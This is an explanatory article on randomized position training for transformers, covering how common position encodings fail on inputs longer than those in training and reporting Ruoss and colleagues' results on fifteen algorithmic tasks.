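# Randomized position training: teaching transformers to handle sequences longer than those they were trained on

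## Transformers, position encodings and inputs longer than those in training

Randomized position training is a way of getting a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to stay accurate on sequences longer than any in its training data. This ability is called length generalization. It matters partly because the computation in a transformer's central operation grows with the square of the sequence length, so training on short sequences takes much less computation than training on long ones.

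Transformers often fail on inputs longer than those they were trained on, even when the task is very simple. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, trained small transformers to reverse strings made up of two symbols. The training strings had at most 40 symbols and the test strings had 41 to 500. The networks got an average of 50.6% to 62.3% of the symbols right across the test lengths, depending on which of five standard methods they used to represent position, while random guessing would get 50%. Each figure comes from the best of 30 training runs, so an unlucky run doesn't explain the low scores.

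One possible cause of poor performance on longer inputs is the way tokens are numbered. Each token normally has a position index (1 for the first, 2 for the second and so on). If N is the longest training length and M is the longest test length (40 and 500 here), the indices from N+1 to M first appear in the test. How much harm this does depends on how the network uses the indices.

### Attention and order

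Tokens are words, pieces of words or, in the reversal task, single symbols. A transformer turns each one into a vector, the embedding, and revises these vectors layer by layer. In every layer, learned matrices produce three further vectors from the vector of token i: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of $q_i$ with $k_j$, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension $d_h$, is the score of token j for token i. The softmax function exponentiates token i's scores and divides each by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output for token i is the average of the values under those weights. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and wrote the operation for all tokens at once as

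$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)V.$$

A layer runs several of these operations in parallel, each called a head, and then passes every token's vector through the same feed-forward network.

The attention formula does not use token order, so shuffling the inputs shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. Raschka (2026), in *Understanding Positional Embeddings in Modern LLMs*, gives the example "The red fox jumps over the gray fox", where swapping the two colours changes which fox does the jumping. Attention without position information computes the same vector for "jumps" in both sentences.

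The reversal task shows how much this lowers accuracy. Ruoss and colleagues used an encoder-only transformer, in which every token attends to every other. They appended as many blank tokens to the input as the answer has symbols and read the whole answer off the blanks in one pass. The blanks are identical, so without position information they must all produce the same output. The best such a network can do is write the more common symbol everywhere. If the symbols are fair coin flips, that strategy gets a fraction of about $\tfrac12+0.4/\sqrt{n}$ right on a string of length n, which averages 52.8% over lengths 41 to 500. Ruoss and colleagues measured 52.8% for their network without a position encoding. With three of the five encodings, the network scored lower than it did without one.

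GPT-style language models are causal, or decoder-only. A mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, so token t attends only to tokens 1 to t. This breaks the symmetry, because the second token averages over two tokens and the hundredth over a hundred. A causal transformer can therefore recover order with no position encoding, a setup known as NoPE. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved this in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* by constructing suitable weights. In their construction, all the keys in one head are identical, so token t gives weight 1/t to each token it can attend to. The value is 1 for the marker that starts every sequence and 0 for every other token, so the head outputs 1/t, which the feed-forward network can convert into t. In a later layer, the query at token t can contain (1, −t) and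 the key at token i can contain (i, 1). Their dot product is i − t, so the scores can depend on distance as well.

The proof shows that such weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that one can estimate each token's index from the internal vectors of trained causal models, though not from those of encoders trained to fill in masked words. Training is not necessary for this, since *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that one can also estimate the index in a causal network with frozen random weights and random input vectors. The estimates improved with depth.

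It is less clear how well this substitutes for a real encoding. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) traces the information to a similarity between the embeddings of nearby tokens, a different mechanism from the 1/t construction. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), networks trained on data with strong position biases learned the biases at both ends of the sequence when they had an explicit encoding, but only the one at the beginning when they had just the causal mask. The paper concludes that the mask biases the network towards early tokens but does not itself implement a position encoding.

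### The encodings and what becomes unfamiliar

A position encoding is a rule that turns position indices into vectors, rotations or adjustments to attention scores. Absolute encodings represent a token's own index, while relative encodings represent the distance between two tokens.

The original transformer used a sinusoidal encoding, which adds to the embedding of token i the vector

$$p_i=\left[\sin(i\theta_0),\cos(i\theta_0),\dots,\sin(i\theta_{d/2-1}),\cos(i\theta_{d/2-1})\right],\qquad \theta_r=10000^{-2r/d},$$

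where d is the size of the embedding. Each sine and cosine pair works like a clock hand. The fastest goes round every 6.3 tokens and the slowest takes tens of thousands. Moving k tokens along turns each hand by a fixed angle wherever one starts, and Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that a network would easily learn to attend a fixed distance back. They also hoped that the scheme would carry over to longer sequences. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, tested that hope on Wikipedia text. A model trained on 512 tokens improved with about 20 extra tokens, held level to 50 and then got worse. The formula supplies a vector for any index, and no coordinate ever leaves the range from −1 to 1. At a new index the combination of hand positions is new, and the slowest hands stand at angles they never reached before.

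A learned encoding replaces the formula with a table. Row i is a vector that the network adds to the embedding of token i, and training adjusts it like any other weight. The table may have no rows past N. If the programmer reserved spare rows, as Ruoss and colleagues did, these still hold their random starting values because no training example used them.

The relative encoding in the reversal experiment comes from Dai et al. (2019), in *Transformer-XL*. It leaves the embeddings alone and changes the score of token j for token i (before the usual scaling) to

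$$s_{ij}=q_i^\top k_j+q_i^\top W R_{i-j}+u^\top k_j+v^\top W R_{i-j}.$$

Here $R_{i-j}$ is a sinusoidal vector for the distance, while W, u and v are learned. The first term compares content. The second lets the favoured distance depend on token i. The third favours certain tokens and the fourth certain distances, both regardless of token i. Adding the same number to every index leaves the scores unchanged. However, a longer sequence contains larger distances, whose vectors $R_{i-j}$ did not occur in training.

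Some relative encodings avoid even this. *Length Extrapolation of Transformers* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that replaces every distance beyond a limit with the limit itself, so no unseen vector can occur. The T5 language model learns one score adjustment per range of distances, and in its original settings all distances from 128 upwards share one adjustment. (FIRE, a later related encoding, feeds a rescaled distance through a learned function.) Training on 512 tokens therefore covers every value that T5's encoding can produce. Yet when Press and colleagues trained a model with T5's encoding at that length, its performance improved only on inputs up to about 600 tokens longer, then declined. Unfamiliar position values alone can't easily explain this decline, although the shared adjustment applies to far more tokens on longer inputs than it did in training.

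Press and colleagues proposed ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, which subtracts a penalty proportional to distance:

$$s_{ij}=q_i^\top k_j-m_h\,|i-j|.$$

The slope $m_h$ differs between heads and stays fixed throughout training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. Longer inputs produce larger penalties than any in training. This hardly affects the steep heads, where a token 39 places away already has almost no weight, but it does change the shallow heads. At slope 1/256, the penalty multiplies a token's weight, before normalization, by 0.86 at distance 39 and by 0.14 at distance 499.

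ALiBi's best results are in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. On inputs of 2,048 tokens, a 1.3-billion-parameter ALiBi model trained on inputs of 1,024 tokens matched a sinusoidal model trained on inputs of 2,048. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that such scores make ALiBi look better than it is, because ordinary text depends mostly on recent words and ALiBi favours them. On string reversal, ALiBi's score of 62.3% was the best of the five but still poor.

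RoPE, or rotary position embedding, comes from Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates pair r of token i by the angle $i\theta_r$, with the same formula for $\theta_r$ as above except that the head size $d_h$ replaces d. Write R(φ) for a rotation by φ. For a single pair, the score becomes

$$\left(R(i\theta)q_i\right)^\top\left(R(j\theta)k_j\right)=q_i^\top R\left((j-i)\theta\right)k_j,$$

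because turning two vectors by the same angle leaves their dot product as it was. Each vector encodes an absolute index, but the score depends only on the distance. Su and colleagues listed flexibility of sequence length among the method's advantages. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that in practice it generalizes to longer inputs only marginally better than the sinusoidal encoding.

The table compares a sequence of 40 tokens with one of 500. The angles are calculated using the dimensions of Ruoss and colleagues' network (embeddings of size 64 and heads of size 8) and the usual base of 10,000.

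| Encoding | Range at 40 tokens | Range at 500 tokens | What is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | slowest hand turns 0.3° | 3.8° | new combinations of sinusoids, new angles in the slow pairs |
| Learned | rows 1 to 40 | rows 1 to 500 | untrained rows |
| Relative | distances up to 39 | up to 499 | vectors for larger distances |
| ALiBi | penalty up to 0.15 in the shallowest head | up to 1.95 | larger penalties |
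| RoPE | slowest pair turns 2.2° | 28.6° | rotation angles never reached |
| NoPE (causal) | no index; 1/t falls to 1/40 | 1/t falls to 1/500 | no position value, though internal signals may be new |

In the reversal test the blanks double the number of tokens, so the actual ranges there were about twice as wide in both columns.

### Fast and slow dimensions in RoPE

In RoPE, an angle repeats after a full turn, so most pairs run out of new angles quickly. Pair r completes a turn every $T_r=2\pi\cdot 10000^{2r/d_h}$ tokens. Llama 2, a 2023 language model, has heads of size 128, hence 64 pairs, and was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Its fastest pair turns once every 6.3 tokens, or about 650 times within a training sequence. Any distance, even 100,000 tokens, puts that pair at an angle very close to many that occurred in training.

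The slowest pair has a period of about 54,400 tokens. Over a full training sequence it turns only 27 degrees, and the cosine of its angle falls from 1 to 0.89. On an input of 8,192 tokens it reaches 54 degrees, and the cosine falls to 0.59. Training did not fit the weights to produce sensible scores for angles between 27 and 54 degrees. Li (2026), in the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers*, reports that 92 of the 128 dimensions complete at least one period within 4,096 tokens and the other 36 do not.

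Counting periods probably understates the problem. At a new distance, each fast pair is at an angle it took in training, but the combination of angles across all 64 pairs is new. Li also cites a finding from LongRoPE2, a 2025 method for extending RoPE to longer inputs, that the slow pairs are trained effectively on an even narrower range of angles than their periods suggest, because few training texts contain dependencies that span the whole sequence.

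By Li's count of published designs, most open-weight language models (those whose parameters anyone can download) used RoPE as of August 2026, often in modified form. Qwen3.6 rotates only part of each query and key, and only in some of its layers. GLM-5 has 64 rotated dimensions and 192 that carry no position information. Both models raise RoPE's base from 10,000 to a million or more, which slows the rotation. Kimi K3 has no explicit position encoding and instead gets order information from a recurrent component whose memory decays along the sequence.

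### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that transformers fail on longer inputs because they encounter unfamiliar position values, meaning an index or a distance between two indices that never occurred in training. Ruoss and colleagues more cautiously call position encodings one of the main failure modes. They also name attention dispersion as a possible cause, in which the softmax spreads its weight over more tokens as a sequence grows and dilutes the weight on the relevant one. Training on short strings may also teach the network a shortcut that works up to length N and fails beyond it, whatever the indices. Or a fixed number of layers may be too few to carry out the procedure on a long input. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

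A transformer with no position encoding (NoPE) never receives an unfamiliar position index, so it seems an obvious way to test whether such indices cause failures on longer inputs. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained causal transformers on problems of up to length 20 and tested them on lengths up to 40. By average rank over ten tasks, the models with no encoding did best. The same group trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 1,024 tokens of program code. Given 1,400 tokens of context from files of 1,500 to 1,750 tokens, the RoPE model's perplexity rose to 252, while the NoPE model's stayed at 2.1. Position values evidently account for much of RoPE's failure.

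They don't account for everything, because the NoPE model also got worse beyond about 1,800 tokens. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) found the same in a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Its perplexity rose on longer inputs, though less than that of a comparable RoPE model. This favours the rival explanations but doesn't rule out a looser form of the hypothesis. If a NoPE network relies on something like the 1/t signal, longer inputs push that signal below any value it took in training. The difference in the signal between neighbouring tokens also shrinks, from 0.0006 around position 40 to 0.000004 around position 500.

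Removing the position encoding also changes what the network can compute, and an encoder without it cannot reverse a string. A more direct test keeps the encoding and the short training strings but changes the position indices, so that every index a 500-token input needs has already appeared in training.

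## How the positions are drawn

Randomized position training makes this change by giving each short training sequence an increasing set of random numbers in place of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The numbers come from the range 1 to L, where L is at least as large as the longest test length M. Ruoss and colleagues used N = 40, M = 500 and L = 2048. Each of their 2,000,000 training steps works like this:

1. Draw a length n from 1 to N, all lengths being equally likely, and generate a batch of sequences of that length.
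2. Draw n different numbers from 1 to L, all sets of n numbers being equally likely.
3. Sort them into increasing order, $i_1<i_2<\dots<i_n$.
4. Give token j the position encoding that normally belongs to index $i_j$.
5. Update the network's weights on the batch and throw the numbers away.

All 128 sequences in a batch share one draw of positions. Testing follows the same procedure, except that the input determines the length and the weights stay fixed. For example, a 500-token input gets 500 newly drawn numbers from 1 to 2048, sorted in order.

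For example, suppose L = 12, the training string is 0110, and the draw gives 9, 2, 11 and 5. Sorting these gives 2, 5, 9 and 11. A later batch might draw 1, 6, 7 and 12.

| Token | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary index | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| First draw | 2 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Second draw | 1 | 6 | 7 | 12 |

The gaps between neighbouring tokens are 3, 4 and 2 in the first draw and 5, 1 and 5 in the second. If the training strings had at most four tokens, ordinary numbering would give the last four tokens of an eight-token test string the indices 5 to 8, which never occurred in training. A random draw might instead give the eight tokens the indices 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 12, all of which occurred many times in training. The network loses any fixed link between an index and a place in the string, and can rely only on higher indices belonging to later tokens from one batch to the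 next.

With random test positions, the same input can also produce different outputs on different runs. Two later methods randomize positions only during training. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) spaces the test indices evenly over the range. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (Mehta, Yin and Durrett, 2026) uses ordinary consecutive numbering at test time.

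### Putting the draw into each encoding

For three of the five encodings, Ruoss and colleagues replace j with $i_j$. The sinusoidal encoding adds the vector $p_{i_j}$ to token j. The learned encoding looks up row $i_j$ in a table of L rows, so training now updates every row. RoPE rotates the query and key by the angle $i_j\theta_r$. With indices up to 2048, the slowest RoPE pair in their network rotates by up to 117 degrees during training, well above the 28.6 degrees that a 500-token input needs.

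The relative encoding uses the distance between the drawn indices, so for tokens a and b, the vector $R_{i_a-i_b}$ replaces $R_{a-b}$ in the score. Even a two-token sequence can therefore produce a distance of 2,047. For ALiBi, the method samples the bias values from the larger range.

When Ruoss and colleagues left the drawn indices unsorted, accuracy fell by 15.7 percentage points on average and by as much as 76.3 points on one task. A drop is expected, because unsorted random indices let an encoder tell identical tokens apart but carry no information about which comes first. The average probably understates the importance of order, since some of the tasks, such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of ones, don't depend on it.

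The networks given unsorted positions did badly even though they had trained on the full range of indices, so seeing the indices in training is not enough by itself. This result does little to explain why ordinary transformers fail on long inputs, because ordinary numbering always keeps positions in order.

### Where the idea came from

At least two other groups worked on similar schemes in 2022. In *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, Li and McClelland (2022) paired the items in each sequence with random labels in ascending order. They called this equivalent to the method in an anonymous conference submission, which Ruoss and colleagues published under their names in July 2023.

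Li and McClelland trained on sequences of 5 to 25 items, tested on 26 to 50, and drew labels from a range that ended at 50. They generated the labels in advance, so each training sequence kept the same ones throughout. Because the range ended at the longest test length, a 50-item sequence had to use every label, which amounts to ordinary numbering. They noted that training covers all labels evenly, whereas under ordinary numbering only the longest sequences reach the last indices. A drawback is that the labels don't represent the true distance between items.

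Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022) addressed a different problem in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*. They trained a graph neural network, which passes information between the nodes of a graph, to carry out classical algorithms. The training inputs had at most 16 elements for most tasks, and the test inputs had 64. The benchmark gave the elements evenly spaced position values between 0 and 1, so the values for longer inputs stayed within the range seen in training but were about four times closer together.

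To stop the network from overfitting to the spacing, Ibarz and colleagues replaced the evenly spaced values with sorted random numbers between 0 and 1. Their example was string matching, where a network could otherwise rely entirely on the pattern and the text having fixed lengths. Average scores on the two string-matching tasks rose from about 3% to 49%, but the team also made many other changes, so one can't credit the random positions with the whole improvement.

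### The gaps between drawn indices

The spacing problem applies to random integers as well, and one can work out its size exactly. Take a draw of n indices from 1 to L, and consider the gap between the indices of tokens j and j+1. There are $\binom{L}{n}$ possible draws. To count those in which the gap is exactly g, delete the g numbers that follow $i_j$, up to and including $i_{j+1}$. This leaves n − 1 chosen numbers among L − g. One can also reverse the step: given any choice of n − 1 numbers from L − g, insert g new numbers after the j-th chosen one and select the last of them. The two counts are therefore equal, and

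$$P(\text{gap}=g)=\frac{\binom{L-g}{n-1}}{\binom{L}{n}}.$$

The formula doesn't contain j, so every gap in the sequence has the same distribution. Setting g = 1 gives n/L. For the mean, note that the n indices cut the stretch from 0 to L + 1 into n + 1 pieces. The same deletion argument works for the pieces at the two ends, so all the pieces have the same average length:

$$E[\text{gap}]=\frac{L+1}{n+1}.$$

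The example worked by hand has L = 12 and n = 4. In one third of the possible draws (165 of 495), a given gap equals 1. The mean gap is 2.6. For L = 2048, the formulas give the following values.

| | 40 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 50 | 4.1 |
| Median gap | 35 | 3 |
| Gaps equal to 1 | 2.0% | 24.4% |
| Gaps above 50 | 37% | less than 0.0001% |
| Three neighbouring tokens with consecutive indices | 0.04% | 6.0% |

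The last row shows that patterns involving several tokens change more than single gaps do. Runs of five consecutive indices, such as 811 to 815, are a more extreme case. A single 500-token test input should contain one or two of them, about as many as two million training draws with lengths from 1 to 40 combined.

These figures leave out the blanks, which double the number of indices needed for reversal. With the blanks included, the mean gap falls from 25 for strings of 40 symbols to 2 for strings of 500, and the share of gaps equal to 1 rises from 4% to 49%.

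### Familiar values, unfamiliar spacing

Some statistics of the indices don't change with sequence length. A token picked at random from a randomly numbered sequence is equally likely to have any index from 1 to L, whether the sequence has 40 tokens or 500. For two tokens picked at random, every pair of indices is equally likely, so the distribution of distances is also the same at any length. In this sense, randomized positions not only cover the range of values needed at test time but also match how often each index and each distance occurs.

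The number of tokens between two indices a fixed distance apart changes with the length of the sequence. A distance of 50 typically separates neighbours in a 40-token sequence, but covers about 12 steps in a 500-token sequence. A network that finds the previous token by looking for an index about 50 lower will therefore go wrong on longer inputs, while one that looks for the highest index below the current one will still work if it can tell close indices apart.

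ALiBi's fixed slopes illustrate the problem. If the bias is the slope times a drawn distance, the steepest head (slope 1/2) subtracts 25 from the score of a token 50 away, which multiplies the token's weight before normalization by about 10⁻¹¹. At a distance of 4, the factor is 0.14. A head that attended almost only to its own token in 40-token training sequences would therefore start attending to neighbouring tokens at test time.

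Spacing varies somewhat during training because the procedure draws a new sequence length at every step. The mean gap is 683 for two-token sequences and 50 for 40-token sequences. The network therefore trains on a range of spacings, but it must still extrapolate from a mean gap of 50 to a mean gap of 4 on longer sequences.

Experiments with other networks suggest that changing the spacing of positions can make a network fail. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues, 2022) describes a graph network that carried out depth-first search, a way of exploring a graph, perfectly on 16-node graphs whose nodes had position values evenly spaced between 0 and 1. The network failed on graphs of the same size when the 16 values lay between 0 and 0.25 instead, so length can't explain the failure. However, only four of the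 16 new values had occurred in training, and training had never varied the spacing, so this change was more severe than any that randomized positions produce.

In an ablation, Shimizu and colleagues trained a RoPE transformer to copy sequences, drawing real numbers instead of integers as position indices. When the training indices were drawn uniformly and the test indices were evenly spaced, exact-match accuracy on longer inputs was 83.7%. Accuracy fell to 15.5% when the training indices clustered near both ends of the range, and to zero when they clustered in the middle. When the test indices had the same clustering as the training indices, accuracy recovered to 81.2% and 81.9%, respectively.

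Poor coverage might explain the zero, since draws clustered in the middle seldom reach the ends of the range. It doesn't explain the 15.5%, because the distribution behind that figure draws from every part of the range at least 64% as often as a uniform distribution does. The network had trained on those values many times, but at a different local spacing.

Randomizing positions also changes the spacing between them, which complicates its use as a test of whether unfamiliar position values contribute to failure on long inputs. If accuracy on those inputs improves, unfamiliar values probably did contribute. If errors remain, the cause might be attention dispersion, a learned shortcut, or the new spacing.

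### How large to make L

A larger range allows longer test inputs, but each index and each pair of indices appears less often in training. In a draw of n indices from 1 to L, a given index appears with probability n/L and a given pair with probability n(n − 1)/(L(L − 1)). When n is equally likely to be any length from 1 to 40, the average of n is 20.5 and the average of n(n − 1) is 533. Two million draws from 1 to 2048 therefore contain each index about 20,000 times and each pair about 254 times. The 128 sequences in a batch have different symbols but share the same positions.

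Quadrupling L to 8192 cuts these figures to about 5,000 appearances per index and 16 per pair. Above an L of about 33,000, the average pair appears less than once. At L = 100,000, an index still appears about 410 times, but the average pair appears only 0.1 times, so most pairs never occur.

Ruoss and colleagues warn that if L is far larger than N or M, training is unlikely to cover enough unique indices, and the network will probably perform badly even on short inputs. The counts support this warning, but how soon performance suffers as L grows should depend on the encoding. In a learned table, training row 700 does not directly improve row 701. Sinusoidal vectors for neighbouring indices are similar, so training on one should help with the other. The relative encoding depends only on the distances between indices, which recur far more often than specific pairs of indices. At L = 2048, a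 distance of 1 appears about 520,000 times in training and a distance of 499 about 390,000 times.

In practice they found that accuracy barely depended on L between 1024 and 8192. They tested this on string reversal and on a task called Missing Duplicate, where the network sees a string written twice with one symbol hidden and must fill it in. For reversal, the four ranges have these statistics, with the blanks included:

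| L | Mean gap, 40 symbols | Mean gap, 500 symbols | Gaps equal to 1, 500 symbols | Appearances of each pair in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 | 12.7 | 1.02 | 98% | 4,100 |
| 2048 | 25.3 | 2.0 | 49% | 1,000 |
| 4096 | 50.6 | 4.1 | 24% | 260 |
| 8192 | 101 | 8.2 | 12% | 65 |

Each pair still appears dozens of times at the largest range, so the sweep stops well short of ranges where low counts would be expected to cause trouble. The sweep also doesn't test how much the change in spacing matters. The mean gap shrinks by a factor of 12.4 from training to test in every row, and choosing a different L can't change this because L + 1 cancels in the ratio of the training gap to the test gap.

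In the top row, where L = 1024, a 500-symbol reversal uses 1,000 of the 1,024 available indices, which is almost ordinary numbering. If this hardly affects accuracy, the test positions probably don't need to look random, at least on these two tasks.

Two million steps is a lot of training for such simple problems, and other groups have found that networks learn slowly with random positions. Shimizu and colleagues used integer draws with L = 512 as a comparison method and trained for 40,000 steps, a fiftieth as many. The networks often had low accuracy even at lengths seen in training, and the researchers took this as a sign that the method needs more steps. Mahdavi and colleagues found that random position values slowed convergence in their graph networks, and they mixed random and evenly spaced values half and half.

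Mehta and colleagues instead enlarged the range gradually. They fine-tuned language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with randomized positions, alone and combined with YaRN, a method that rescales RoPE's slower rotations to fit longer inputs. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the top of the range grew from about 8,000 to 16,000 over five passes through the training data. The task was to find and reproduce one earlier reply from a long conversation. Without the gradual increase, the average score on inputs longer than those in training was 4.1 points lower for randomized positions alone and 6.2 points lower for the combination with YaRN.

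The benefit seen in these averages was not consistent across lengths. On the longest inputs, plain randomized positions did slightly better without the gradual increase (55.1 against 52.8), though each length band had only about 30 test examples. The reason a gradual increase would help is also unclear. The training conversations had 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so a range of 8,000 keeps the mean gap between about 1 and 2. The early passes therefore gave the model practice with spacing close to the ordinary spacing it gets at test time. The benefit could come from that practice or from the slow growth of the range.

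Under any schedule, drawing M different indices requires L to be at least M, so one has to know before training starts roughly how long the test inputs will be. Ruoss and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method, though they point out that it is a much weaker requirement than training on long sequences. If an input is longer than L, the extra tokens need indices above the range, and Shimizu and colleagues note that the original problem of unfamiliar values then returns. Mehta and colleagues tested on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens after drawing positions only up to 16,000, but their model already supported 32,000 tokens before fine-tuning, and YaRN extended that range by a factor of four at test time.

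## Results on fifteen algorithmic tasks

Ruoss and colleagues tested the method on fifteen small problems, each with one correct answer that a short program can compute for an input of any length. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues had assembled this benchmark in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) to see which kinds of neural network learn a rule from short inputs and apply it to long ones. They grouped the tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks problems by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. Regular tasks need only a fixed number of internal states. Deterministic context-free tasks also need a stack, where the machine can access only the top item. Context-sensitive tasks need a tape that the machine can read at any point.

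| Task | Level | Example input | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs: are the first and last symbols equal? | regular | 00110 | yes |
| Parity Check: is the number of ones even? | regular | 000110 | yes |
| Cycle Navigation: walk round a ring of five places (0 = stay, 1 = forward, 2 = back) | regular | 010211 | 2 |
| Stack Manipulation: carry out the commands, then read the stack from the top | context-free | abbaa, pop, push a, pop | abba |
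| Missing Duplicate: fill in the hidden symbol of a string written twice | context-sensitive | 100110_1 | 0 |
| Odds First: symbols 1, 3, 5 and so on, then 2, 4, 6 | context-sensitive | 011100 | 010110 |
| Binary Addition, lowest bit first | context-sensitive | 101 + 1 | 011 |
| Bucket Sort: sort digits from 0 to 4 | context-sensitive | 421302214 | 011222344 |

In Reverse String, the model outputs the input backwards, and in Duplicate String, it outputs the input twice. Three tasks involve arithmetic modulo 5: evaluating an expression without brackets, evaluating one with brackets, and solving an equation for an unknown. The last two are Binary Multiplication and Compute Sqrt, the task of finding the square root of a binary number, rounded down.

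### The experiment and its scores

Ruoss and colleagues used the encoder from the reversal experiment, with five layers and about 250,000 parameters, and kept the same lengths and range (N = 40, M = 500, L = 2048). They compared the five randomized encodings with the five ordinary ones and with no encoding. They trained each combination of task and encoding 30 times, using ten random seeds for each of three learning rates.

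A run's score is the share of answer symbols it gets right, averaged over the test lengths. The main results give the best score from the 30 runs. Delétang and colleagues had used the best run in their study because it better indicates whether a network can learn the right algorithm at all. They counted a task as solved if the score reached 90%.

The table covers twelve of the fifteen tasks. "Best ordinary" is the highest score from any ordinary encoding or from the network without an encoding. The last five columns are for randomized positions.

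| Task | Guessing | Best ordinary | Sinusoidal | Learned | Relative | ALiBi | RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Pairs | 50 | 96.4 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 81.5 | 100.0 |
| Bucket Sort | 20 | 91.9 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Missing Duplicate | 50 | 56.5 | 52.5 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 79.7 | 88.7 |
| Reverse String | 50 | 62.3 | 75.6 | 52.9 | 95.1 | 77.1 | 69.9 |
| Stack Manipulation | 50 | 57.5 | 72.8 | 69.1 | 77.9 | 70.6 | 68.2 |
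| Duplicate String | 50 | 52.8 | 72.4 | 53.0 | 75.1 | 68.9 | 68.9 |
| Cycle Navigation | 20 | 61.9 | 59.0 | 49.7 | 58.8 | 29.8 | 73.6 |
| Odds First | 50 | 52.8 | 65.9 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 64.7 | 65.6 |
| Binary Addition | 50 | 54.3 | 64.4 | 61.7 | 64.5 | 56.2 | 60.2 |
| Parity Check | 50 | 51.9 | 52.6 | 52.6 | 52.2 | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| Binary Multiplication | 50 | 52.2 | 52.1 | 51.9 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 51.7 |
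| Compute Sqrt | 50 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 53.3 | 51.2 | 52.3 |

On Reverse String, for example, randomized relative positions raise the best score from 62.3% to 95.1%. Guessing rates differ between tasks, so 61.9% on Cycle Navigation, where the guessing rate is lower, is a better result than 61.7% on Binary Addition.

Ruoss and colleagues report an average gain of 12.0%. This figure is in percentage points and matches the rise in the best score on each task, averaged over all fifteen, from 55.0% with ordinary positions to 67.0% with randomized ones. The gain on individual tasks ranges from −0.1 points on Binary Multiplication to 43.5 on Missing Duplicate. Five tasks (Missing Duplicate, Reverse String, Duplicate String, Stack Manipulation and Odds First) account for three quarters of the total gain. All five require the network to find particular symbols by their place in the sequence, so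 one would expect unfamiliar position values to do the most harm on these tasks.

The best ordinary scores are within 0.1 points of those in the earlier benchmark paper on every task. Several people worked on both papers, and agreement this close suggests that the two share training runs, so it shouldn't count as an independent replication.

### Tasks that the method solves

With randomized positions, four of the fifteen tasks pass the 90% threshold: Even Pairs, Bucket Sort, Missing Duplicate and Reverse String. The first two already passed with the ordinary relative encoding, so the method adds Missing Duplicate and Reverse String, which pass only when randomized positions are combined with the relative encoding.

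Missing Duplicate gives the strongest support for the hypothesis. The answer is a single symbol, so 100.0% means that the network answered essentially every test input correctly. The network was the same size as before, and its training strings were no longer than before. The ordinary networks therefore cannot have failed because five layers were too few, because attention could not pick out the right token among 500, or because strings of 40 symbols contained too little information to learn the rule.

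It is harder to rule out that networks learn a shortcut under ordinary numbering. A network could memorize that symbol 7 matches symbol 19 when the input has 24 symbols, and memorize such pairs for every length up to 40. Random numbering makes these pairs useless, so it might help by forcing the network to learn a more general rule, as well as by making the indices familiar.

The way ordinary networks fail at reversal also fits the hypothesis. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, He and Wu (2026) trained transformers of the same depth and width and report that one that reverses 40 symbols without error is at chance by length 50. Attention dispersion should grow gradually, and 50 symbols is only a quarter more than 40, so the abrupt drop looks more like something breaking just past the training length, perhaps because the position values are unfamiliar or the network memorized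 a shortcut.

Randomized positions helped more on Even Pairs and Bucket Sort than a comparison of the best scores shows. Among the ordinary encodings, only the relative one solved these tasks, and RoPE scored 51.0% on Even Pairs and 30.6% on Bucket Sort. With randomized positions, four of the five encodings solved Even Pairs and all five solved Bucket Sort.

In Bucket Sort, the order of the input doesn't matter, but the network has to determine each blank's place in the output to fill it with the right digit. Under random numbering, a blank's index gives only a rough idea of that place. For an input of 270 digits, estimates based on the index alone would typically be off by six to ten places near the borders between digits, which would make about a tenth of the output wrong. The networks scored 99.5% to 100.0%, so they must also use the other tokens to determine a blank's place.

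### Tasks that improve without being solved

Stack Manipulation, Duplicate String, Cycle Navigation, Odds First and Binary Addition improve by 10 to 22 points but stay well below 90%. A network would score about 75.1% on Duplicate String, the accuracy reported, if it knew half the symbols and guessed the rest. It would match the Binary Addition score if it knew 29% of the symbols and guessed the other 71%.

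For Duplicate String and Odds First, the best ordinary score is 52.8%, from the network without a position encoding. Writing the more common symbol everywhere gives the same score, as in the reversal task. No ordinary encoding did better than ignoring order, so randomized positions partly succeeded on two tasks where the ordinary encodings failed completely.

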